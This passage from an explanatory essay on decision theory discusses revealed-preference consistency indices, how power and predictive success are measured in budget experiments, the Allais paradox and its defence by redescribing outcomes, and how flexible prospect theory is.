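Setting e to 0.9 shrinks the budget for each of Ruth's purchases, (2, 4) and (4, 2), to £9. The bundle she rejected each time cost £8, so the purchases still conflict. At 0.8, each rejected bundle costs exactly the shrunken budget. The purchases then don't imply that she strictly prefers either bundle, and she may be indifferent between them. Her efficiency index is therefore 0.8.

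The Houtman-Maks index is the smallest number of purchases an economist has to throw out for the rest to be consistent. For Ruth it is one out of two. Houtman and Maks, who worked with the strong axiom, wrote a program that finds every smallest set of purchases whose removal breaks all the cycles. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, objected that this method throws out a purchase even if it barely conflicts with the others. He also thought Afriat's single number gives too little information about which purchases cause the inconsistency, so he proposed a separate efficiency score for each purchase.

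Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. A trader could buy each of Ruth's two bundles in the week when she doesn't want it and sell it to her in the week when she does, at the price she pays that week. He would buy each bundle for £8 and sell it for £10, making £4 on sales of £20, so the index is 20%. In general, for a cycle of purchases, the index is the total the trader could make this way divided by the total the shopper spent.

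### Does 0.8 mean that she wastes a fifth of her money?

Varian wrote that the efficiency index allows a consumer to "waste" a fraction 1 − e of her income at each observation, and many later papers describe a score of 0.8 as 20% of income wasted. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that a consumer wastes money only if she could have achieved the same goal for less. That goal can't be a level of utility, because no utility function fits her choices.

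Perhaps a shopper could have bought the same bundles for less. Echenique tests this with an example. With budgets scaled up to £10, a shopper buys (4, 8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (10, 0) at prices (1, 0.5), which gives her an efficiency index of 0.8. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost her £8 and £5, a total of £13 instead of £20. The saving of 35% matches the money pump index.

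Polisson and Quah defend the efficiency index by giving it a more careful reading. A score of 0.8 means that, leaving aside hair's-breadth differences, two things are true:

- There is a utility function by which she never spent over 20% more of her budget than she needed to reach the utility of what she bought.
- By every well-behaved utility function, there is at least one purchase where she could have reached the same utility and saved 20%.

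The index limits the waste in the worst single purchase and doesn't measure the total waste, as Ruth's case shows. Under the utility function min(rice + 2 × lentils, 2 × rice + lentils), her first bundle, (2, 4), scores 8. In week 1, (4, 2) would have given her the same score for £8, so she overspent by £2, as she did in week 2. Under another utility function, her week 1 purchase was perfect and she overspent by just over £2 in week 2, so she wasted only a little over 10% of what she spent in the two weeks.

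Polisson and Quah also give a reason to distrust the calculation in which bundles swap weeks. A shopper can be consistent without buying her bundles in the cheapest order. For example, she might buy (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). Swapping the bundles would cut her total bill from 10 to 8, yet her purchases satisfy GARP. She may have made the second purchase for a festival, when she wanted more food even though it was more expensive.

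The two sides are closer than they sound, since Echenique also recommends the cost-efficiency wording and objects mainly to papers that speak loosely of waste. His other objection is harder to answer. He describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten and Bob alternates, yet both have an efficiency index of 0.8. The Houtman-Maks index does distinguish them, since we need to discard only one of Alice's purchases but five of Bob's. In another of Echenique's examples, a shopper whose two sets of tastes are further apart gets the *higher* efficiency score. Polisson and Quah's explanation of what the score means doesn't justify calling the person with the higher score more rational.

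Choosing another index also involves a trade-off. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index for increasing, continuous utility functions can both reserve a perfect score for records that satisfy GARP and avoid jumping when the data change slightly. In their example, a shopper buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) in week 1 and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) in week 2, spending 12 each time. The first bundle would also have cost exactly 12 in week 2, so she violates GARP. She would have satisfied it by buying slightly less of the first good and slightly more of the second in week 1. The efficiency index is a perfect 1 in both cases, while the Houtman-Maks index jumps from one discarded purchase to none.

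The theory also doesn't determine what score is good enough. Varian suggested 95% as a critical value, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", echoing the usual level in statistics. If an economist chooses a cut-off before seeing the score, a shopper can still fall short of it. Seeing a score of 0.8 and then deciding that 0.8 is close enough is a post hoc adjustment, much like deciding after Ruth buys a pear that the apples must have been stale.

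## What the budget experiments found, and how hard the test is to pass

A shopper with no preferences can still satisfy GARP. Suppose a man has Ruth's £10 a week to spend on rice and lentils, and each week he picks a point on his budget line at random, with every point equally likely. In week 1, rice costs £1 a kilo and lentils cost £2, so he buys between 0 and 10 kg of rice. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and he could afford his week 1 bundle only if it contains no more than 3⅓ kg of rice, which has a one in three chance. The chance that he could have afforded his week 2 bundle in week 1 is also one in three. He violates GARP only if both are true, which happens one time in nine.

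In 1962 Gary Becker wrote about consumers who divide their money at random between goods. If the goods are rice and lentils, they spend half their money on rice on average, so when its price doubles they buy, on average, half as much. A large group of them has an ordinary downward-sloping demand curve, and its average purchases are the same as if each consumer were maximising rice × lentils. Economists can therefore derive a law of demand without assuming that anybody is rational. This is useful for forecasting sales, but it means that a fall in sales after a price rise is poor evidence of rationality.

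The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the model when people chose in some other way. In 1987 Stephen Bronars measured it by simulating a large number of people choosing at random from a set of budgets and calculating the share who violated GARP. For Ruth's two budgets the power is one ninth, or 11%. More budgets usually raise it, because each new purchase can conflict with any of the earlier ones.

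A high pass rate means little, then, until we know how many random choosers would have passed too. Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied to consumer demand in 2011, subtracts one from the other:

predictive success = share of people who pass − share of all possible choices that would pass.

If 95 out of 100 shoppers pass on Ruth's two budgets, predictive success is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. Suppose another experiment uses so many budgets that only 5% of possible choices would pass, and 60 out of 100 people do. Its predictive success is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so it supports the model much more strongly even though 40 people failed. A negative figure would mean that people were less consistent than if they had chosen at random.

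Both calculations depend on how random choice is modelled. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, object that it is arbitrary to assume random choosers pick evenly along the budget line, and that people who really chose at random might do it quite differently. One alternative is to draw the simulated choices from those real subjects made.

### Children, gifts and lotteries

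In a laboratory, economists can set budgets that cross often, and they know exactly which bundles each person could choose. Berry, Harbaugh and Krause (2001), in *Garp for kids*, gave consumption choices to 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and college students. Even the 7-year-olds satisfied the axioms considerably more often than random choosers would have. The 11-year-olds did better, and the students did no better than the 11-year-olds. Mathematical ability made no difference, which fits Friedman's view that people can behave like maximisers without doing the calculations. It also fits the possibility that the children followed a simple rule, since a child who always takes the bundle with the most sweets will pass.

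In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller tested generosity with a dictator game, in which one person divides some money with a stranger who has no say. Gifts, like refusals in the ultimatum game, are evidence against the assumption that people care only about their own money, but a utility function can include the stranger's money as a second good. Andreoni and Miller varied the price of giving, which turned the game into a budget test.

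Suppose a woman divides ten tokens between herself and a stranger. In round 1 each token is worth £1 to her and £2 to him, and in round 2 the values swap. She keeps eight tokens in round 1, so she gets £8 and he gets £4. In round 2 she keeps two, so she gets £4 and he gets £8. In each round she could have had the other round's outcome using only eight tokens. No utility function that increases with both people's money fits her choices, because she gave more when giving was more expensive. She would have passed the test if she had kept every token in both rounds, or given every token away.

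In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a subject saw a budget line and clicked on a point to divide her money between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked an account with equal odds, and she earned only what was in it. A subject could be perfectly consistent whether she was cautious and split the money to get the same amount either way, or cared only about the average and put everything in the cheaper account.

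Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, and every one of them violated GARP. Of the real subjects, 269 (22.8%) had no violations. The average efficiency index was 0.881 for the real subjects and 0.659 for the simulated ones. More than half of the real subjects scored above 0.925, against about 5% of the simulated ones.

So more than three-quarters of these people were not maximising any fixed, increasing utility function over the two amounts, although most were far from choosing at random. A defender of the model could adjust it after the fact in many ways to fit these results. Choi and colleagues mention slips of the mouse, miscalculation, rules of thumb and reference points that shift between rounds. They had allowed for slips of the mouse by treating allocations within one point of each other as the same.

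They used the efficiency index to measure how well each person makes decisions, rather than trying to explain the other violations away, and asked whether it predicts anything outside the experiment. It seems to predict wealth. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the member who handles the finances scored one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. The main estimate, from 517 households, was 18%, and it changed little after further adjustment for things like past income and attitudes to risk.

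The link between consistency and wealth is a correlation in a fairly small sample, and whatever makes people choose carefully in the experiment may also make them careful with their own money. But the link is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is a maximiser by definition, because then consistency would not vary between people and could not correlate with wealth.

### Two years of groceries

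Shoppers' choices appear to be even closer to utility maximisation than those of experimental subjects. Cherchye and colleagues analysed the food purchases of 494 American households from 1991 to 1993, grouped into up to 26 four-week periods per household. About 84% of the households violated GARP, but the average efficiency index was 0.95 and the median was 0.97.

These scores may be high because the test is easy. The usual procedure presumes that a shopper is a maximiser until her purchases conflict, so a record too short or too uniform to contain a conflict counts in the model's favour. Cherchye and colleagues reverse the burden of proof. They presume that she chooses at random, and give up that presumption only if her purchases are too consistent for chance. Their test works as follows:

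1. For each period, work out the proportions in which she bought the goods, such as one part rice to two parts lentils.
2. Shuffle these proportions among the periods. Keep each period's prices and total spending as they were, and calculate the efficiency index of the shuffled record.
3. Do this for every possible order, or for a large random sample of orders if there are too many. Find the share of shuffled records that score at least as high as the real one.

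If Ruth ignored prices, her real record should be no more consistent than a typical shuffled one. Cherchye and colleagues give an example with nine purchases and an efficiency index of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orders of those purchases, 2.49% score 0.984 or more, so the test would reject random choice at the 5% significance level but not at the 1% level. Ruth's two weeks of purchases could never pass this test, because they have only two possible orders and the share scoring at least as high as her real record can't fall below a half.

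The advantage is that the random shopper buys the same mixtures of goods as the real shopper, but at different times. Researchers therefore don't have to assume that she sometimes spends her whole budget on one good, such as lentils.

Cherchye and colleagues first applied the test to a longer version of the giving game, in which 76 people each made 50 decisions about dividing money with a stranger. They rejected random choice at the 5% level for 82% of these people, but for only 30% of the 494 households. The test could not distinguish most of the high-scoring households from shoppers who ignore prices.

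That doesn't prove that the other 70% were choosing at random. A woman who always buys two parts cereal to one part milk perfectly maximises a utility function in which cereal is no use without milk, but the test can never distinguish her from a random shopper, because shuffling her proportions changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such people from their definition of a maximiser by assuming that more of any one good is always better. A couple with different fixed proportions who toss a coin to decide who does the shopping would also count as a random consumer, though each of them has settled tastes.

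Cherchye and colleagues also tested the households against a narrower model, in which utility is the money left over for other things plus some function of the food, so an extra pound left over is always worth the same. This model fits the purchases worse, with a median efficiency index of 0.84, but they could now reject random choice for 39% of households. So many patterns of shopping fit the general model that fitting it is weak evidence that a household maximises utility. Fewer patterns fit the narrower model, so a household that comes close to it gives better evidence.

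### The same people in a shop and an experiment

If the efficiency index measures a general ability to make good decisions, people who score well in an experiment should also score well on their real shopping. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this on 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of how much meat and vegetables each customer bought each month in 2019 and 2020. They then invited the customers to make 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, much like those in the Dutch experiment.

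The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but customers' scores in the experiment were uncorrelated with their scores in the shop. Chen and colleagues got the same result with the Houtman-Maks index, the money pump index and another measure of inconsistency. They also used Cherchye's shuffling test, which classed 77% of the customers as approximate maximisers in the experiment and 23% in the shop. Customers classed as maximisers in the experiment were no more likely than the others to be classed as maximisers in the shop.

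Chen and colleagues had checked the power of the shopping data using Bronars' method and found it adequate. Simulated shoppers who chose at random with the same budgets averaged more than 0.9 for only 6% of customers. The shuffling test is much less encouraging, probably because real shoppers vary their purchases less than Bronars' random ones. Suppose Ruth always buys roughly equal weights of rice and lentils without looking at the prices. In week 1 she buys 3.2 kg of rice and 3.4 kg of lentils, and in week 2 she buys 3.4 kg of rice and 3.2 kg of lentils. Each time she has bought more of the more expensive food, and her purchases conflict. But either bundle would have cost £9.80 in the other week, compared with the £10 she spent, so her efficiency index is 0.98.

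Even if there is a general ability, limits in the shopping data could explain the missing correlation. Shopping receipts don't show a customer's budget or what food she already had at home. To test the data, Chen and colleagues also had to treat all meat as one good and all vegetables as another, and assume that a customer's tastes for the two don't depend on what else she buys. The correlation was still close to zero when the researchers used only pork and leafy vegetables, or assumed that all customers faced the same prices.

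Tastes may also have changed with the seasons. A defender of the model could say this about any inconsistent shopper, but Chen and colleagues tested it. If people want different food in spring and autumn, combining the two seasons should lower their scores more than combining two random halves of the same purchases. Combining the seasons lowered scores by 0.012, compared with 0.009 for the random halves. The difference is statistically significant but too small to explain many shoppers' inconsistency.

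A second experiment tested whether food was the problem by having 302 other customers divide tokens between two accounts, divide money with another person, and buy ham and tomatoes. Correlations between consistency scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. In the shop, correlations between scores for different pairs of foods, or for different pairs of years, never exceeded 0.19. So consistency carries over a little, at least between tasks that look alike on a screen. It may be several skills, or it may be a single skill that the shopping scores are too noisy to reveal.

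### How far from maximising could someone be and still pass?

Bronars and Cherchye both compare people with random choosers, but someone can depart from maximising without choosing at random. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) ask how many purchases an economist needs to observe to detect a shopper who departs from maximising by a given amount.

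An economist who takes the frequentist view of error asks how often a test would go wrong if someone repeated it many times, with the shopper's habits fixed and the budgets drawn at random. A true maximiser never violates GARP, so the test never wrongly rejects her and can go wrong only by passing someone it ought to reject.

Gauthier and colleagues bound the chance of this by assuming that a small change in prices or income never changes what she buys by more than a known multiple of the change. Each purchase then limits what she could have bought on similar budgets, and enough purchases approximately determine what she would buy on any budget. If her behaviour differs from every maximiser's by more than some distance ε on average, no maximiser's behaviour can fit the record, and she fails. For any ε, they can calculate how many purchases are enough for her to fail with, say, 90% probability.

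The number of purchases needed grows quickly as ε shrinks. With four goods, the number their theorem guarantees to be enough grows more than a hundredfold when ε is halved, though fewer may be enough in practice. In their simulations, small or moderate samples were enough to detect large departures, but detecting small departures from general utility maximisation still took large samples. Testing models with more structure, such as expected utility, took far fewer purchases.

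A shopper who passes the test with ten purchases has therefore shown only that she isn't wildly inconsistent. Gauthier and colleagues admit that their bounds are hard to use on real data, because nobody knows exactly how sharply a shopper's purchases can respond to prices. Even so, it is better to argue about ε than about whether she is "rational", because we can use ε to work out what kind of failure the test could have found.

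### Pass marks and habits

Most papers still use a fixed pass mark for the efficiency index, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The median score in the Dutch panel was 0.93, so most of the panel would count as maximisers with a pass mark of 0.90 but not with 0.95.

The same pass mark is also harder to reach in some tests than in others. Suppose rice and lentils cost £1 and £1.10 a kilo in one week and the reverse in the next, and Ruth spends £10 each time. A random chooser would violate GARP 23% of the time, twice as often as with Ruth's usual prices. But everyone would pass with a mark of 0.90, because £10 worth of food in one week always costs at least £9.09 in the other, which keeps the efficiency index from falling below 0.909.

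The shuffling test avoids this by setting a separate standard for each person's record, but the economist still has to choose a significance level. Cherchye and colleagues reject random choice for 10% of their households at the 1% level, 30% at the 5% level and 40% at the 10% level. These levels are at least familiar from the rest of statistics, and each is the probability that a random chooser would pass by luck.

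A perfect score can come from a simple habit. If Ruth always spends half her money on rice and half on lentils, her choices perfectly maximise rice × lentils, even if she has no opinion about either food. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put everything in the blue account every time would also get a perfect score of 1. Her choices would maximise the amount in the blue account, which is an odd goal because the red account is just as likely to pay and is often cheaper. Only 29 of the 1,182 subjects (2.5%) nearly always chose the same end of the budget line.

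Chen and colleagues found signs of a more common habit, choosing options near the middle. About a quarter of the people in their second experiment did this reliably when the two prices were similar. Of those who did it with the two accounts, 45% also did it when dividing money with another person, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Some of the consistency that carries over from one task to another may therefore come from a habit of clicking near the middle.

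A person who chooses by habit, without comparing the options, can also get a high score, so a high score is weak evidence that someone compares the options and picks the one she wants most. This is no objection if the economist claims only that some fixed ranking fits the person's choices, because choices made by habit can fit one too.

Choi and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that subjects maximise a utility function that depends only on the money and the odds. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, so such a subject should have made the mirror-image choice if the prices of blue and red had been swapped. They added these imaginary choices to each subject's record and recalculated the efficiency index. This test also rules out utility functions that favour one colour for its own sake, so someone who always chose blue would fail badly. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733,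 though some fall was likely because adding choices to a record can never raise its score. A subject who fails the new test may still be maximising something, but if so, she cares about more than the money and the odds.

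## The Allais paradox and the redescription of outcomes

The stricter test of the Dutch subjects did not settle how they combine the money and the odds. In expected utility theory, people choose the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of questions designed to show that a reasonable person might not choose this way.

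Someone draws one of 100 numbered balls. The table gives her prize, in millions of francs, under each of four options.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

She first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D. Allais expected a prudent person to take A, which makes her rich for certain. In the second choice she will probably win nothing whichever option she takes, so she may as well take D, which has the bigger prize.

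No utility function over money fits both choices. If she prefers A, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0),

and adding 0.89 u(0) to both sides gives

0.89 u(0) + 0.11 u(100) > 0.90 u(0) + 0.10 u(500).

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so she must prefer C, however cautious she is. On a scale where u(0) is 0 and u(500) is 1, she should take both A and C if u(100) is above 10/11, or about 0.909. Her choices of A and D would require u(100) to be both above and below that number.

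She has broken Leonard Savage's axiom, the sure-thing principle. Balls 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by this principle they shouldn't affect either choice. Without those balls, the two questions are identical. Allais replied that a risk can feel different depending on the other possible outcomes. Ball 11 is the only ball that leaves her with nothing under B, but it is one of ninety that do so under D.

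### How often people choose A and D

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. Their accepted manuscript, which includes two more experiments and has 9,152 pairs of answers in all, lists results for each experiment. The table shows six of these results, from work by Conlisk, by Huck and Müller, and by Baillon and colleagues.

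| Subjects and prizes | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Conlisk: students, imaginary millions | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk: students, same gambles in three steps | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller: Dutch public, imaginary millions | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller: Dutch public, real prizes up to $28 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller: students, real prizes up to $28 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues: students, real prizes up to $23 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

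Everyone else chose A and C or B and D, as expected utility requires. Across the experiments with imaginary money, A and D was about three times as common as B and C. With real money, B and C was slightly more common. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that describing the gambles as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raises the share of people choosing A and D by 13.5 percentage points. Larger prizes and a middle prize close to the top one also raise it. Imaginary money seems to add about 10 points, but that estimate is not statistically significant once they allow for similarities between experiments from the same article.

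They conclude that the paradox is fragile. The pattern Allais predicted is fragile, but the reverse pattern, B and C, violates the sure-thing principle just as much, and more than half of the subjects in the last row chose it. In Allais's own question, B pays more on ten of the eleven balls for which A and B pay differently, and A pays more on one. Baillon and colleagues split these chances almost evenly, which tends to produce the reverse pattern.

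Nearly all the students passed, but this is weaker evidence for expected utility than it looks. Their version of A paid about $5.60 for certain, while B paid about $7.80 on average with only a 1% chance of nothing. Almost anyone would choose B and then D, whether or not they were maximising expected utility.

### Could mistakes explain it?

People who tossed a coin for each answer would produce all four combinations equally often. Blavatskyy and colleagues could reject that prediction in all but nine of the 83 experiments. A more plausible idea is that people maximise expected utility but sometimes slip. One slip turns a consistent pair of choices into an inconsistent one. If slips are equally likely in both questions, A and D should be about as common as B and C, which is far from what Conlisk found.

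But slips may well be more likely in the second question, because an 11% chance looks much like a 10% chance. Suppose everyone really prefers A and C, and slips 5% of the time in the first question and 30% of the time in the second. Then 28.5% of people will choose A and D, and only 3.5% will choose B and C. A lopsided result could therefore come from people whose preferences fit expected utility.

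If such mistakes alone explained the pattern, and people answered each question correctly more often than not, fewer than half of them would choose A and D. But in seven of the 83 experiments, all using imaginary money, more than half did (57% when the seven are pooled). Mistakes of this kind can't easily explain the 56% who chose B and C for real money either. Another way to test the theory is to ask people to value the options instead of choosing between them. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares the two methods.

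### Nothing, after turning down a fortune

A defender of expected utility can accept the choices and deny that they conflict, on the grounds that getting nothing after taking B is a different outcome from getting nothing after taking D. A woman who takes B and draws ball 11 gets nothing, knowing she could have had 100 million francs for certain. If she takes D and draws ball 11, she also gets nothing, but she was never offered a certain fortune.

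Write 0* for "nothing, after turning down a certain 100 million". Choosing A now means that

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0*),

and choosing D means that

0.11 u(100) < 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

The derivation no longer works because adding 0.89 u(0) to the first inequality doesn't produce the expected utility of D. Both inequalities hold if u(0*) is low enough.

How low u(0*) must be depends on u(100). With u(0) still at 0 and u(500) at 1, we can write u(0*) as −r, where r measures the regret. If u(100) is 0.9, r has to be more than 0.1. If u(100) is 0.5, the regret has to be more than 4.5 times as bad as winning 500 million is good. So the defence is less plausible if the woman's other choices show that she values 500 million much more than 100 million.

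The new theory rules out some choices only if the defender restricts r. If r can be any number, positive or negative, all four combinations of choices fit. If r has to be positive, nobody should choose B and C, because anyone who takes B despite the regret should take D when there is nothing to regret. Most of Baillon's subjects would then be evidence against the theory, unless the defender claims that they took pleasure in having dared to gamble.

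A defender who fixes the size of r makes the theory easier to refute. Suppose earlier choices show that a woman's u(100) is 0.9 and her r is 0.2. She should then prefer a certain 100 million to a 91% chance of 500 million, but not to a 92% chance. Without the regret, she would take the 91% chance. If the defender can choose a new r for each gamble, the theory no longer makes this prediction. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that the defence's flexibility has a drawback, since "no longer is zero the same as zero".

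Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, raise a different problem, which is that the defender has applied regret to only one cell of the table. A woman who takes A and draws ball 3 might regret missing 500 million. One who takes D and draws ball 11 might regret not taking C, which would have paid 100 million. If she compares the options ball by ball, the possible regrets in the second question are exactly the same as in the first:

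| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | u(500) − u(100) | 0 | 0 |
| B or D | 0 | u(100) − u(0) | 0 |

Someone who wants to keep her greatest possible regret small will therefore choose either A and C or B and D, but not A and D. Regret theories can produce the paradox if each option has its own draw, because then she can't tell what the option she rejected would have paid. So if regret is the explanation, people should stop choosing A and D once they understand that the same ball decides both options.

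Disappointment explains the paradox better. A disappointed person compares her prize with what the same gamble might have paid her, rather than with another option. In David Bell's 1988 theory, disappointment grows with the gap between the prize and the gamble's average. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing after B than after D, and a cautious person can prefer A and D. But this makes the value of drawing ball 11 depend on what the other balls would have paid, which violates the sure-thing principle, the axiom that the redescription was supposed to save.

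The defender may also have picked the wrong feature of the outcome. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) think people choose as Allais predicted because they hate getting nothing, rather than because they love certainty. Giving "nothing" a very low utility wouldn't explain these choices, since the contradiction holds for any value of u(0). People would have to be especially averse to going from no chance of getting nothing to some chance of it. An experiment can separate the two explanations by making the worst prize a small sum of money. People should then still favour A if they love certainty, but not if they only dislike getting nothing. In laboratory experiments, Stecher and his co-authors found support for the dislike of nothing and little or no evidence for the love of certainty.

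Grant et al. (2016) argue that Allais's experiment isn't a convincing challenge, because a very small doubt about what the participants had in mind is enough to overturn it. The algebra shows one way this could happen. If a woman's u(100) is 0.909, she is almost indifferent in both questions, and an r of just over 0.001 makes A and D consistent. But this works only for people who are close to indifferent, and it is hard to believe that over half the subjects in some experiments were that close.

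### When the menu changes what an option means

Redescription can be easier to test when no risk is involved. In one of Sen's cases, a woman takes the medium slice of cake when there are three sizes, but the small slice when only the small and medium are available. This breaks the rule that an option chosen from a large menu should still be chosen when other options are removed. She avoids taking the biggest slice out of politeness, like a guest who leaves the last apple.

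One redescription includes what each slice leaves for everyone else, such as "the medium slice, leaving the small and the large". No option then appears on both menus, so her choices can't conflict, but they also don't predict anything. Another redescription ranks the slices by size. Both options on the smaller menu, the largest and second-largest slices, are then also on the bigger menu, and she takes the second-largest each time. Baccelli and Mongin say that both redescriptions satisfy the rule only vacuously. That seems wrong about the second, because she would have failed the test if she had taken the larger slice from the smaller menu. The second redescription also predicts that she will take the second-largest of four slices.

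The visitor who is offered a choice of tea or cocaine goes home because he has learned something about his friend and no longer wants tea in that house, not because he is following a rule about menus. If this is right, he should also go home if a neighbour tells him about the cocaine and the friend offers only tea. If he already knew about the cocaine, the offer shouldn't make any difference. In both cases the redescription can be tested because the feature it mentions, the size rank of a slice or the visitor's knowledge, can be varied separately from the menu.

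### Broome's rule

The philosopher John Broome wanted a rule for when a redescription is legitimate. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Maurice's preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering count as different outcomes. If they do, he can rank the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second.

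Redescribing the outcomes in the same way removes any cycle from anyone's preferences. Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that Broome recognised this could make the requirements of rationality vacuous. Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Whether this restores any content depends on what "rational" means, and Baccelli and Mongin distinguish two readings. On the first, a preference is rational if it fits with the person's other beliefs and desires. Maurice doesn't want to be a coward, so he may treat staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on whether he turned down the mountains. But a man who just dislikes turning down mountains may do the same, so the rule excludes very little. On the second reading, the desires themselves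 need a justification. The rule then excludes much more, but applying it requires deciding whether cowardice is worth worrying about, which is a judgement about how to live and, in Maurice's case, close to a moral one.

Broome's rule predicts people's choices poorly, though it may be acceptable in a theory of how they ought to choose. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects it because someone can prefer one outcome to another even if rationality requires indifference between them. Suppose Ruth buys an apple instead of a pear, but buys the pear if the apple has a leaf on its stem. If there is no good reason to care about the leaf, the two apples are the same outcome under Broome's rule and her choices count as inconsistent, even though an economist who had noticed the leaf would have predicted both purchases.

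For prediction, it would be better to distinguish outcomes whenever the person prefers one to the other. The philosopher Lara Buchak finds this principle in the work of James Dreier. Offering Ruth both apples at once would show whether she prefers one. But nobody can offer Maurice a choice between his two ways of staying at home, because each includes what he has turned down. For the same reason, nobody can choose directly between 0 and 0*. Dreier suggests asking people whether they see the outcomes as different. That would probably work for the visitor who went home, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that most people facing Allais's choices would understand the question. Researchers would need other evidence, such as whether a single value of r predicts a person's choices across several gambles.

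### A formula with more parameters

Other economists and psychologists responded to Allais by changing the formula. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. In both, people judge prizes as gains or losses from a reference point and give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility does. For gains, a popular version has three parameters. The utility of a prize z is z^α, so someone with a low α sees little difference between a large prize and a huge one. Each probability p gets a weight

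w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The parameter γ controls the curvature of the weights, and δ raises or lowers them. If both are 1, w(p) = p and the model reduces to expected utility.

In the cumulative version, the best prize gets the weight w of its probability, and each lower prize gets the amount by which its own probability increases w. On the scale where u(0) is 0 and u(500) is 1, a person prefers A to B if

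u(100) > w(0.10) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)] u(100),

and D to C if

w(0.10) > w(0.11) u(100).

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, w(0.10) is 0.25, w(0.11) is 0.26 and w(0.99) is 0.91. Both inequalities hold if u(100) is between about 0.73 and 0.96. Raising the chance from 10% to 11% adds only 0.01 to the weight, while raising it from 99% to certainty adds 0.09. This fits Allais's idea that certainty is special.

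But the formula can also produce B and C if γ is above 1. With all three parameters free, Allais's two questions can't refute it, because some choice of parameters fits each of the four possible pairs of answers. A larger set of gambles might refute it, and the strength of that test depends on how many of the possible combinations of answers the theory rules out.

### Fitting data that nobody produced

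*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) measures this by fitting theories to made-up data. It uses an experiment in which people said what guaranteed sum each of 25 gambles was worth to them. One gamble pays 20 Swiss francs with 95% probability and nothing otherwise. According to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026), 179 people valued it at 15.16 francs on average, less than its average payout of 19 francs.

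The first of their two measures is completeness, which comes from *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). It is the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures. The baseline prediction is that people value each gamble at its average payout, and the best possible prediction is the average of what they actually said about it. The baseline's mean squared error is 98.32 and the best possible is 61.87, because people disagree with each other. Prospect theory's error, on answers held back from the fitting, is 63.75. Its completeness is therefore

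(98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87) = 0.95.

Restrictiveness measures how badly the theory fits answers that nobody gave. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Invent an average valuation for each of the 25 gambles at random. Each valuation has to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a plainly better gamble can't have a lower valuation than a worse one.
2. Choose the parameters that bring the theory as close as possible to these invented valuations.
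3. Divide the theory's remaining error by the baseline's error, and average the result over many sets of invented valuations.

A score of 0 means that the theory can fit anything, and a score of 1 means that it does no better than the baseline. Prospect theory scored 0.29, which means that it removed about 71% of the baseline's error even on random data.

This resembles measuring a budget test's power with simulated shoppers, except that it also considers how close the inexact fits are. Selten's measure of predictive success counts only exact fits. A formula with three parameters can exactly fit almost none of the possible sets of 25 valuations, so it would count as extremely restrictive on Selten's measure even if it came close to fitting all of them.

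The 2020 preprint also gives scores for simpler versions of the theory, which fix some of the parameters at 1:

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
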